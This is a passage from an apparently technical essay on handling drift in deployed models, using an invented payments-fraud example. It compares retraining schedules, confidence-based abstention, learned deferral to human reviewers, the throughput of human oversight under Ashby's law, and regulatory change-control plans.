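The main simulated stream had 10,000 cases. Halfway through, the rule that determined the right answers changed suddenly, changed gradually over 1,000 cases, or began to alternate between two versions every 1,000 cases. The table shows accuracy after that point for a model that stayed frozen between retrains.

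| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a fixed threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change in the error rate | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Regular retraining did best under sudden and gradual change, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. It did worst of the three active policies under recurring change, because a fixed schedule matches the switches only by luck, but this disadvantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

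The threshold policy often failed because it used up its retraining budget too early. When new versions took effect quickly, it retrained an average of 11.7 times in response to noise before the change and had no budget left afterwards. A longer deployment delay raised its accuracy under sudden change from 49% to 72% by making it retrain less often. Dasari doesn't recommend slow deployment, however.

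These experiments favour the schedule in some ways. Every stream contained a change, and unused retrains had no value, so a policy gained nothing by waiting and saving retrains. The study also added artificial changes to real records of network attacks and loans, so a frozen model's 29% accuracy on the network data does not measure how fast such models decay naturally.

*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts how much capacity computer systems will need, gives a more favourable view of alarms. In most cases, retraining after a detected drift was about as accurate as retraining every month and took less time, though monthly retraining was still better for some series. Combining a regular schedule with extra retraining after an alarm seems sensible, but Dasari did not test it.

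The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when the model also made a small update after every case. None of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. On the simulated stream, all three active policies reached about 77%, as did never retraining. By the time a full retrain was due, the small updates had already adapted the model.

That result comes from a simple linear model that received the right answer immediately after each prediction. The payments company investigates only 100 of its 10,000 daily cases, and some answers arrive weeks late. A model that updates after every case is also no longer frozen, so the company could no longer test one fixed version before relying on it.

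### Comparing the cost of retraining with the cost of mistakes

None of these policies considers whether a retrain is worth its price. Regol and colleagues make this comparison explicit. They minimise

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in each period),

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. Suppose a retrain costs the payments company as much as 9,000 mishandled payments. The company handles about 300,000 payments a month, so α is 9,000/300,000 = 0.03. A retrain that reduces the failure rate by one percentage point pays for itself if the improvement lasts more than three months.

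Nobody knows the future error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with a simple regression. Its inputs are the date of a model's training data, the date of the cases it will handle, the gap between these dates, and some statistics about how the data have shifted. The forecast is a range of possible error rates. At each step, the method estimates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. It retrains if retraining has the lower 95th-percentile cost, which is the cost that the forecast gives only a 5% chance of exceeding.

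Averaged over a wide range of values for α, the method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets tested and came a close second on the other, flight delays. Some differences were very small, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on restaurant reviews. The advantage was clearest on photographs of wild animals, where the method's cost was 3.05 and the next best method's was 3.74.

The results for predicting electricity prices show how it behaves. CARA is an earlier method that also considers cost, and "perfect foresight" is the best schedule given all the error rates in advance.

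| Method | Retrains if expensive (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrains if cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained once on average regardless of cost, which was too often when retraining was expensive and too seldom when it was cheap. The forecasting method retrained more often when the cost was lower, but still too seldom when retraining was cheap.

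Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of retrains worth doing, T − √(α/L). T is the number of periods, and L is the most that one more period's training data can change the error rate. With T = 8, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the limit is below one. That is correct, because retraining in every period could reduce total error by at most 0.36, and one retrain is only worth doing if it reduces total error by more than α. But the limit is wrong when α is small. With one period, L = 1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.9, which would rule out retraining even if a retrain reduced the error rate from 100% to zero.

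The method needs earlier datasets to learn from (seven in the main experiments), and it assumes that past decay predicts future decay. That assumption might be reasonable for gradual changes in customers' habits, but it would be less reliable for a new type of fraud.

### A schedule for the payments company

In the invented payments example, three new types that the model's inputs can distinguish grew from nothing to 9% of cases in six months, or 1.5 percentage points a month. Suppose this continues, with new types appearing as the earlier ones level off. Each retrained version then handles every distinguishable type in its training data and fails on types that appear later.

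Let t be the number of months between releases, and d the delay in months between a version's newest training data and its release. The delay includes labelling, training, testing and approval. On the day of release, the version is already d months out of date, so it fails on 1.5d points of traffic. Just before the next release, this has grown to 1.5(d + t). The average is

1.5 × (d + t/2).

| Months between releases (t) | Delay in months (d) | Average share of cases failing | Failures a day |
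|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.75% | 375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.00% | 300 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25% | 225 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.50% | 150 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1.50% | 150 |

With a delay of one month, even continual retraining cannot bring the average below 1.5%. Shortening the delay by one month helps as much as shortening the retraining interval by two months. A company that already retrains monthly may therefore gain more from faster labelling or approval than from more frequent training.

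If one retraining has to finish before the next can start, the interval can't be shorter than the delay. With a one-month delay, this limit raises the best possible average from 1.5% to 2.25%. Dasari found a similar problem when retraining was scheduled every 500 cases but the delay was 520. Every second retrain was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrains took place.

We can now work out a sensible interval from the cost. Per month, retraining costs α/t and the part of the failures that depends on the interval costs 0.015 × t/2. The total is lowest when

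t = √(2α/0.015).

With α = 0.03, the best interval is two months. It would be four months if a retrain cost four times as much, and one month if new types appeared four times as fast. The delay adds the same cost whatever the interval, so it doesn't change the best interval unless the two affect each other.

This arithmetic depends on new types continuing to appear. If the same three types kept growing, one retrain would deal with them permanently, and a regular schedule would waste money. The arithmetic also assumes that the model learns a type perfectly as soon as it enters the data, but a real model would need enough labelled examples. Those labels are noisy and cost money, which are both reasons to wait a little longer before retraining.

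### What a new version can and cannot fix

Suppose the company retrains its six-month-old model on fresh cases that staff have investigated, and the new version makes the best use of its inputs. It will give the three distinguishable new types the right procedures, using three of the four previously unused procedures. Failures fall from 1,200 a day to 300, and I(D;R) rises to 3.30 of the 3.41 bits that the job requires.

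The remaining failures are frauds that look exactly like type 8, and the model cannot learn to tell them apart however often it is retrained. The new version could learn to hold all 1,400 lookalike payments, but this is worth doing only if missing a fraud costs more than about 3.7 times as much as holding a payment unnecessarily. If these frauds keep growing by half a percentage point a month, they will make up 6% of all cases after a year, regardless of the retraining schedule.

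The model at the children's hospital may have a similar limit. Nurses there don't routinely record vital signs when a patient arrives, so the model never received them. Weekly retraining kept its AUC close to the original 0.85 for five years but did not raise it. Vital signs might have helped, but retraining on more records without them could not give the model a particular child's heart rate.

Missing actions are a similar problem. If a new kind of case needed a thirteenth procedure that nobody had built, the staff labelling it would have to choose the least bad of the existing 12. The new version would then learn to make the same choice, and its score on the labelled cases might look perfect.

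Retraining can fix mapping errors that don't show up in I(D;R), as in the mod-4 example, where every response was off by one. But the training data must include the procedures that would have worked. If the company instead trains the new version on the old version's decisions without checking their results, the new version will learn the same mistakes.

Sometimes it is enough to *recalibrate* a model, which means adjusting its probabilities or alarm threshold without changing its weights. This could help where a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong, as with the kidney models. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested a detector of abnormal behaviour in a physical system and found that recalibration worked only partly. Recalibrating a model from 2015 with data from 2017 kept the false-alarm rate steady in 2019, but the model could no longer detect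 the abnormal events. The researchers concluded that the physical system had changed and that retraining was the more reliable option.

The benefit of even successful retraining may not last. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the web domains that malware generates automatically. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but much higher ones within a year or two, so the paper describes the benefit of yearly retraining as short-lived at best.

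A new version can also lose abilities the old one had. Ashby's homeostat did this after he joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre, so they had to move together. The switches changed settings until the joined magnets were stable. When Ashby removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because its new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

Similarly, if the payments company trains each version only on the last three months, the model may lose its ability to handle cases that occur mainly in the tax season. In Dasari's loan data, a model that made small updates after every case was slightly less accurate with regular retraining (70.2%) than without it (71.5%). Dasari attributes this to each retrain using a small set of recent cases and briefly discarding what the model had learned earlier. Keeping some older cases in the training data should reduce this risk, and testing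 each new version on them would show whether it had worked. Their labels also need checking, since concept drift will have made some of them wrong.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, try to avoid frequent retraining, which they consider impractical in many hospitals because of the cost of expert labels, computing and regulatory approval. They fit a separate model to each past period and to the present, discard mixtures of these models that do badly on current patients, and choose the final model whose worst result across the remaining mixtures is best. On records from 2005 to 2021, this made predictions of suicide risk more stable through the pandemic and a change in diagnostic codes. The method relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past and present, which is plausible for many changes in a hospital but less so for a new kind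 of fraud.

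## Passing cases to people

However often the payments company retrains its model, the model won't be able to separate the 300 daily frauds from the 1,100 genuine transfers that look the same to it. An employee who phones the customer might find out in a few minutes whether a transfer is genuine. Escalating cases to people may therefore help where retraining can't, but the model usually selects which cases they see.

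### What a person adds

Ashby notes that people who want an outcome regulated can either regulate it themselves or build a machine to do it. A machine is often worth building because most disturbances recur. A cough reflex removes specks of dust for a lifetime, and a coastal lifeboat goes out again and again. One of the few exceptions Ashby can think of is an observatory preparing for a supernova, which is unlikely to happen twice in the director's career.

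A frozen model is suited to recurring cases, because training fits it to large numbers of similar examples. It has little basis for deciding what to do with a payment unlike any before. A person can ask what the company is trying to achieve and choose accordingly, but without relevant information they will be guessing too.

People may also have more information than the model. The model's responses can carry no more than I(D;X) bits about the disturbance D, where X is everything the model receives. If Z is what only the person can find out, the person's limit is I(D;X,Z), which is never lower and is often higher. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs doesn't have this advantage.

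A person may also be able to take actions that are not among the model's 12 procedures. An employee might persuade a frightened customer to hang up on the fraudster, or ask another bank to freeze the money.

### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

The simplest way to choose cases for escalation is to escalate those where the model's confidence is low. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), the model gives its answer h(x) if a confidence score g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. The score is often the highest probability the model assigns to any answer. The share of cases the model answers is its *coverage*.

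The confidence threshold can be set by comparing the loss from a mistake with the loss from passing a case to a person. If these losses are 1 and c, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. For example, if the loss from passing a case to a person is a tenth of the loss from a mistake, the threshold is 90%.

Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with one that ranks cases perfectly, so that it answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the model is right in a share a of all cases, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

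1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The illustrative payments model is right 88% of the time. With a perfect ranking, it would answer 8,800 cases a day correctly and pass the 1,200 it would get wrong to people.

No ranking based on the model's inputs can do this. The best ranking would start with the 7,700 cases from the seven old types that nothing else resembles, followed by the 1,400 lookalikes, each with a 79% chance of being genuine, and then the 900 cases from the three recognisable new types. The model could therefore answer only 77% of cases without mistakes. To answer 88%, it would have to include 1,100 lookalikes, and about 236 of those would be frauds.

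Rabanser and Papernot call this part of the gap irreducible, because the inputs don't determine the answer. Other parts come from a model that is too weak to learn the best rule, a score that ranks cases in the wrong order, too little test data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. They also show that recalibrating the scores usually does little to close the gap. Lowering every score changes how many cases fall below a fixed threshold, but not their order.

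### Learning when to defer

Using a fixed cost c assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would review these cases is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, takes account of when the person is likely to be wrong. It reduces to the fixed-cost method if the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

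Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when every mistake costs the same and reviews are free. The model should defer when

max over y of P(y given x) ≤ P(the expert is right, given x).

Suppose a reviewer is right about a certain kind of case 70% of the time. The model should answer such a case if its best answer has an 80% chance of being right, and defer to the reviewer if that chance is only 60%.

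To train a model to do this, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers and minimise

−log p(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer).

The second term rewards deferring on cases that the expert got right. Let q be the probability that the expert is right about a case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training gives each answer y the output P(y given x)/(1 + q) and "defer" the output q/(1 + q). Choosing the largest output then follows the rule above. In the first example, the model's best answer gets 0.8/1.7 = 0.47 and "defer" gets 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, so the model answers.

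Training both parts together can also help a model with limited capacity. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the data contain two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups does badly on each. If it learns to pass the larger group to the expert, it can specialise in the smaller one.

The method needs records of experts' past decisions. A company that has just automated a task may have many, but they describe the old mix of cases.

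### Both methods after the environment changes

Both methods rely on probabilities that can become wrong when the environment changes. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on other kinds of text. The table shows the share of sentences in which a model with half a billion parameters made at least one mistake.

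| Text | If the model answers everything | If it answers only where it is most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings, as in training | 34% | Under 2%, answering 40% of sentences |
| Financial news | 59% | Roughly 15–25%, answering a small share |
| Tweets on general topics | About 95% | No usefully large group with few mistakes |

Abstaining worked very well on familiar text and fairly well on news. On tweets, almost no answers were correct, so there was little to select. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

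The best measure of confidence also changed between filings and tweets. The probability of the whole output predicted mistakes best on filings, with an AUC of 0.84, but its AUC fell to 0.63 on tweets. The AUC for the probability of the name alone fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. Zheng and colleagues suggest that most of the output is fixed formatting, which the model predicts confidently whatever the text. A team that chooses its confidence measure using test data from the time of release may therefore choose one that fails later.

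Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 frozen image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated disturbances such as cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were still confident enough to answer nearly every case. If a company had sent only low-confidence cases to reviewers, they would have had almost nothing to do while most of the answers were wrong. A low escalation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is doing well.

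*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar but more gradual trend. As images became more distorted, abstaining became steadily worse at separating easy cases from hard ones.

Part of the reason is that a confidence score reduces a lot of information to one number. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that one common image model describes each picture with 768 internal features. Near any picture, these features can vary in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on the confidence score. Their method, CANARY, also measures how far a picture's features are from those of correctly classified training pictures of the same predicted class. Without changing the model's weights, it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift, but the improvement was often small. The method cannot help with the payments company's frauds, because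 identical inputs give identical features.

Some evidence is more favourable to thresholds. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested shadow-detection models on overhead images of cities absent from their training data. In 59 of 63 combinations, there was some confidence threshold at which the model did as well as one trained for that city. All four exceptions were in Phoenix, the most distant city. Even where such a threshold exists, a team would need labelled images from the new city to be sure it had chosen a strict enough one.

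Learned deferral may be more fragile than thresholds. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned methods with five based on uncertainty, using 101,442 photographs of the inside of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method mostly passed people the photographs with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added visual noise, accuracy on the remaining photographs fell as the method deferred more, because it was deferring photographs the model was more likely to classify correctly than the ones it kept.

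The uncertainty methods generally did better, but only two of them kept working as intended on the noisy images. The best was SWAG, which samples many plausible sets of weights and measures how much their predictions differ. The comparison covers only one dataset and two learned methods, so it doesn't settle which approach is better in general. On real photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, none of the models classified well enough to make deferral worth testing.

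Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for severe shift before relying on confidence in individual cases. The payments company could do this with the detectors it uses to monitor its inputs. If they showed that most cases had become unfamiliar, the company could stop the model from answering at all instead of adjusting its threshold.

### What the payments company would have to review

Suppose the company has a detector for unfamiliar inputs that catches 80% of the three recognisable new types and also flags 5% of everything else. Each day it passes on

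0.8 × 900 + 0.05 × 9,100 = 720 + 455 = 1,175 cases,

and misses 180 of the 900. If a reviewer can investigate 60 cases a day, this takes 20 reviewers. They will find that about three in five of the cases really did need a different procedure, which is a reasonable return on their time.

The frauds are harder to pass to people. At release, every case that looked like type 8 was type 8, so the model is probably very confident about all 1,400 lookalikes. Neither a confidence threshold nor a deferral rule learned at release would send many of them to people.

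Retraining on properly investigated cases would help somewhat, because the model could learn that these inputs are genuine only 79% of the time. If reviewers who phone the customer are right 95% of the time, Mozannar and Sontag's rule would then send them every lookalike. If each review instead had a fixed cost, the model would send all the lookalikes when that cost was less than 21% of the cost of a mistake, and none otherwise. In both cases, the rule cannot separate the 300 frauds from the genuine cases.

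Like a label-free detector, any escalation rule that uses only the model's inputs has to treat two cases with the same X alike. If it escalates half of the frauds with a given X, it will on average escalate half of the legitimate cases with that X too. Escalation chosen by the model is therefore limited by the model's own sensing shortage. Madras and colleagues' framework allows for a person who uses both X and Z, but the decision to defer depends on X alone, so Z is used only after the person has received the case.

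To catch all 300 frauds, the company would have to send all 1,400 lookalikes to people, which takes 24 reviewers. With capacity for only 600 cases, it would catch

600 × 300/1,400 ≈ 129 frauds,

and the other 171 would go through. A better model with the same inputs would not raise this figure, but a tenth more reviewers would raise it by about a tenth.

Reviewing all the lookalikes as well as the detector's cases would mean 2,505 cases a day, after allowing for the roughly 70 that would appear on both lists. This would take 42 reviewers, although the company presumably bought the model to save labour. At some point it would be more sensible to stop using the model for a given type of case.

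Delay adds to the problem. If the company queued all 1,400 lookalikes each day but could review only 600, the queue would grow by 800 a day. After five days it would hold 4,000 payments, almost a week's work. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the company would lack temporal variety, since a correct decision that arrives a week late may be no use. The company would do better to pick 600 at random to review each day and let the rest go through, unless it would rather hold genuine payments than risk missing frauds.

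### Random audits and outside triggers

The model cannot single out the frauds, so the company needs a way to choose cases without relying on it. One way is to audit cases at random. These audits show how many failures escalation misses, and the company can also use them to detect change. If people investigate only the cases the model passes to them, the company will record no failures among the rest, however many there are.

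Madras and colleagues cite work by Attenberg and colleagues on how people can audit a model for gaps in its knowledge, particularly rare cases, which models have difficulty finding on their own.

The alternative is a trigger from outside, such as a customer's complaint or a warning from another bank. Suppose banks share a list of suspicious accounts that includes the payees in 60% of the frauds and 2% of the genuine lookalikes. The company could then review the lookalikes that match the list, which would be 180 frauds and 22 genuine payments.

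The table compares these options, assuming that reviewers recognise every failure they see. "Failures" includes both the frauds and the three recognisable new types.

| How the company chooses cases | Reviews a day | Failures found | Reviews for each failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | 1,175 | 735, including about 15 frauds by chance | 1.6 |
| All lookalikes | 1,400 | 300 | 4.7 |
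| 600 lookalikes at random | 600 | 129 | 4.7 |
| 600 of all payments at random | 600 | 72, including 18 frauds | 8.3 |
| Lookalikes on the shared list | 202 | 180 | 1.1 |

The shared list does best because it contains information about the disturbance that X lacks. There are 0.75 bits of uncertainty about whether a lookalike case is a fraud, and the list removes about 0.28 of them. That is enough for the company to catch more frauds with 202 reviews than it would by reviewing 600 lookalikes at random.

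Outside triggers also miss some cases. A list of suspicious accounts, for example, doesn't help once fraudsters open new accounts. The company should therefore keep some of its review capacity for random audits. If it has 600 reviews a day and moves 100 of them from the lookalikes to a random sample, it will catch about 20 fewer frauds a day, but it will have a chance of discovering the next new type of fraud while that type is still rare.

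### The limits of human review

All these figures assume that reviewers are always right, but people's performance varies, sometimes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who interpreted mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy patients.

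Mou and colleagues found something similar in a much easier task. In a public dataset of people labelling small photographs, nine annotators were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks, so passing these checks doesn't guarantee steady performance.

Payments staff won't necessarily clear genuine payments at the same rates as the radiologists cleared their cases. If they did, they would wrongly hold about 190 of the 1,100 genuine lookalikes at the early-morning rate and 311 at the late-morning rate. The second figure is higher than the number of frauds they are looking for.

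Fatigue also affects the deferral rule, because the reviewer's probability of being right changes over time. Mou and colleagues' method tracks this by giving the model a running record of whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct. It did better than ordinary learned deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the reviewers in these tests were simulated. The record has gaps because it covers only the cases that the system passes to the reviewer.

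The method assumes that the reviewer changes while the task stays the same, but at the payments company both change. If reviewers begin to make more mistakes, they may be tired, or they may be seeing a new type of fraud. Sending them fewer cases would help if they are tired but could be harmful if the fraud is new.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the model. Suppose the review screen shows the procedure the model chose, and reviewers accept it without phoning anyone 30% of the time. They would catch only 210 of the 300 frauds even if the company sent them every lookalike. A reviewer who always accepted the suggestion would add no information, because the response would again depend only on X. The company could hide the model's choice until the reviewer has decided, but this would make reviews slower.

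Madras and colleagues note that people can be less accurate than a model even when they have more information. The comparison between a model and its reviewers therefore has to use the reviewers' actual results.

Skill is harder to measure because its loss may become visible only when the model stops working. If the company had to withdraw the model, it would need 167 people to handle 10,000 cases a day. By then, its 24 reviewers might have spent months on suspicious transfers and hardly seen an ordinary refund. Giving them some routine cases each week would keep them in practice but use some of their capacity.

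The company can measure all these effects by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. With 200 such cases and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is roughly two percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop as large as the radiologists' if the company compares times of day as well as monthly averages.

### Human throughput and amplification

One can argue more generally that human review cannot keep up with AI systems. A reviewer who chooses among 12 procedures 60 times a day supplies at most 60 × 3.58, or about 215 bits a day. The payments job requires 10,000 × 3.41 = 34,100 bits a day, so doing it by hand would take at least 159 people. If AI systems handled a hundred times as many payments, doing the job by hand would take almost 16,000. People do not get faster as machines do, so their share of the decisions must shrink until they no longer control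 the outcome.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the number of decisions requiring a person grows with the system. The law concerns only variety that matters to the outcome. A system could become much larger while producing the same number of questions that only people can answer, though it would be rash to count on this. The conclusion also depends on people having to choose each response themselves.

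In his last chapter, Ashby disputes the second assumption. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a small handle because the engine supplies the power. Similarly, Ashby writes that the law of requisite variety prohibits "any direct and simple magnification but it does not prohibit supplementation". A person can build or choose a regulator that gets most of its information from other sources.

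For example, someone who corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the designer gets back about 36 times that amount in regulation in the first year. Ashby also imagines twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot adjust every room by hand, but they may be able to maintain 2,000 air conditioners. The extra information comes partly from the rooms, because each air conditioner senses its own room without going through the men.

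The payments company can do the same. A table that assigns one of 12 procedures to each of 12 types takes at most 12 × 3.58 = 43 bits to specify. A machine that applied the table and made the best use of the model's inputs would supply about 33,000 bits a day. The managers choose the table, and the rest comes from the payments.

This reply has two limits. First, Ashby's thermostat is worth building because the same disturbances recur. If the right procedures changed every day, someone would have to choose a new table every day, and much of the gain would disappear. Second, a machine can use only the information that reaches it, so adding a line to the table for the frauds would not help.

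Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied Ashby's ideas to whole organisations. Beer's *viable system model* divides an organisation into five functions, each of which deals with variety that the others cannot handle:

| Function in Beer's model | At the payments company |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the work | The model and the reviewers handle payments |
| 2. Coordinate the units doing it | Software shares out cases so that two people don't work on the same one |
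| 3. Manage present operations, including occasional audits | Managers set review capacity and order random investigations |
| 4. Look outward and ahead | Analysts study new kinds of fraud |
| 5. Set policy | Directors decide which outcomes are acceptable |

The model is recursive, meaning each working unit contains the same five functions. The units absorb most variety where it arises, so the directors don't need to know about each payment. Beer also includes an *algedonic* channel, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent signals past the normal hierarchy. A sudden cluster of fraud complaints, for instance, could go straight to someone with the authority to stop automatic transfers.

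Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn this idea into a condition for overseeing AI agents:

human variety × amplification ≥ the agents' variety at its peak.

They want organisations to use this as a test, with evidence such as records of how much variety reviewers can handle and how quickly escalated cases reach them. The test is more useful than a general promise of human oversight because people have to ask where the amplification comes from. But as with Ashby's K, the inequality will always appear to hold unless an organisation measures the amplification separately, for example by checking how many cases a new rule decides correctly. The agents' variety should also exclude anything that doesn't affect the outcome.

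Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with studies of documented failures, available tools and public deployments. These studies may show where organisations have problems, but they don't measure how much amplification each organisation achieves.

They also describe a paradox. The better a company becomes at deploying agents automatically, the faster the interactions among those agents outgrow the capacity for oversight. They cite a review warning that agents built on the same underlying model can fail together. Ashby's twenty mechanics would have the same problem. If each air conditioner broke down once every 100 days at a random time, each mechanic would have about one repair a day, but if a common fault stopped all of them on the same morning, each mechanic would have 100. Copies of one frozen model have the same weights, so a change that makes one of them fail is likely to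 make them all fail.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law sometimes requires human oversight. Telukunta and colleagues describe Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring oversight by people who can interpret a high-risk system, intervene in it and override it. Writing in August 2026, they say authorities can enforce the article for high-risk systems from that month. Legislators can postpone such dates, so a company should check the version of the Act in force. It also needs legal advice on whether its system counts as high-risk, because Ashby's work doesn't settle that question.

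Telukunta and colleagues argue that oversight without requisite variety is only ceremonial. Suppose the payments company made its 24 reviewers responsible for overseeing all 10,000 payments. Each would have about 417 a day, or 69 seconds per payment over eight hours, compared with eight minutes when investigating 60. They could still override the model, but they would rarely have time to phone a customer. Without that call, they would be judging the lookalikes from the same inputs as the model, and their authority to override it would not help them recognise the frauds.

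## Choosing a remedy, with a worked assessment

The payments company can retrain its model, give it new inputs or new actions, pass cases to people, or stop using it for part of the work. These remedies fix different failures, so the company should diagnose the failure before choosing one.

| Failure | How to recognise it | What can repair it | How to confirm the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping error | A competent person with the same inputs and actions gets the case right | A note in the model's context, or retraining | Run the repaired model on fresh, investigated cases of every type, including the old ones |
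| Sensing shortage | Two cases have the same inputs but need different responses | A new input and then retraining, or escalation to people who can find out more | Check that the new input differs between the two groups, then that the model handles both correctly |
| Response shortage | People who know all the facts find that no available action works | A new action and then retraining, or escalation to someone who can already take that action | Try the new action in real cases and see whether the outcomes are acceptable |
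| Unfamiliar cases that seldom recur | Investigators keep finding failures that have little in common | Escalation | Audit the cases that the model kept as well as those it passed on |
| Any failure that costs more to repair than the work is worth | Every other remedy is too expensive or too slow | A narrower task | Check that the excluded cases no longer reach the model, and find out what happens to them |

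Some failures need two remedies in sequence. A model trained without a certain input has no rule for using it, so connecting a new data source usually doesn't help until the company retrains the model. A language model may be an exception, because a note in its context can explain what the new information means.

The confirming tests measure outcomes because a retrained model can match every label while customers still don't get what they need, for example when none of the available procedures fits their case.

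### Narrowing the task

Most of these remedies increase the information that responses carry about disturbances. Narrowing instead removes some of the disturbances, which lowers the requirement in Ashby's inequality. If the company stopped using the model for the 1,400 daily cases that look like type 8, the job would require 3.16 bits per remaining case instead of 3.41. The model's inputs could supply all 3.16 bits because they distinguish every remaining type.

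Narrowing the range of cases a model is given helps when it removes situations that the model can't handle, which are often not the common ones. The number of bits per case is not always a good guide to what to exclude. If 90% of a model's cases are of one type and the rest divide equally among eight others, the entropy is about 0.77 bits per case. Excluding the common type would raise it to 3 bits, because only the varied cases would remain.

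Designers of automated vehicles narrow the task by specifying an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the driving system to work, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A taxi that operates only on dry city streets doesn't need a response to black ice. The term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. At level 3, a person has to take over when the system signals them to, whereas at level 4 the system has to bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

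This kind of boundary works only if something can detect when the vehicle is about to cross it. A vehicle can easily compare its position with a map, but it may not detect ice until it skids. Similarly, the payments company can exclude all the lookalikes, but it can't exclude only the frauds.

In medicine, manufacturers restrict a device's *intended use*, which covers its purpose and often who should use it and for which patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes a hypothetical program that analyses pictures of skin lesions. The manufacturer has validated it with one camera, for use by primary healthcare providers. A version for patients to use on their own would need a new submission to FDA because it would introduce new, unaddressed risks. The software might be just as accurate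 when patients use it, but a doctor can also examine the lesion and ask questions, which absorbs some of the variety that the software would otherwise have to handle alone.

Chin and colleagues treat the ability to change or abandon an unattainable goal as part of being in control. For instance, a retailer might close its shops and sell only online. But they also list giving up at the first failure as a way to lose control, and narrowing a goal can amount to giving up in this way.

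Narrowing also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the model's own results. The excluded disturbances still occur, and either someone else deals with them or nobody does. On an icy day, the taxi's passengers may drive themselves. A patient who lives far from a clinic gets no help from software that only healthcare providers may use. If the payments company turns away the lookalikes, it avoids 300 frauds a day but also refuses 1,100 genuine customers. Its failure rate on the remaining cases would improve, so anyone reporting that rate should also report how many cases the company turned away and what happened to them.

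### Predetermined change control plans

A company that often retrains its model needs a rule for deciding whether each new version is fit to release. FDA has an official scheme for this for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a significant change to a device. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, FDA reviews certain changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission if it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

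The current guidance is FDA's August 2025 version, which has the same title. It asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new submission. A manufacturer should work from the 2025 text, but FDA's 2024 version has the same three parts and shows how much a manufacturer has to settle beforehand:

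| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out in advance |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Each specific change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at some sites |
| Methods: data | How it will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the developers |
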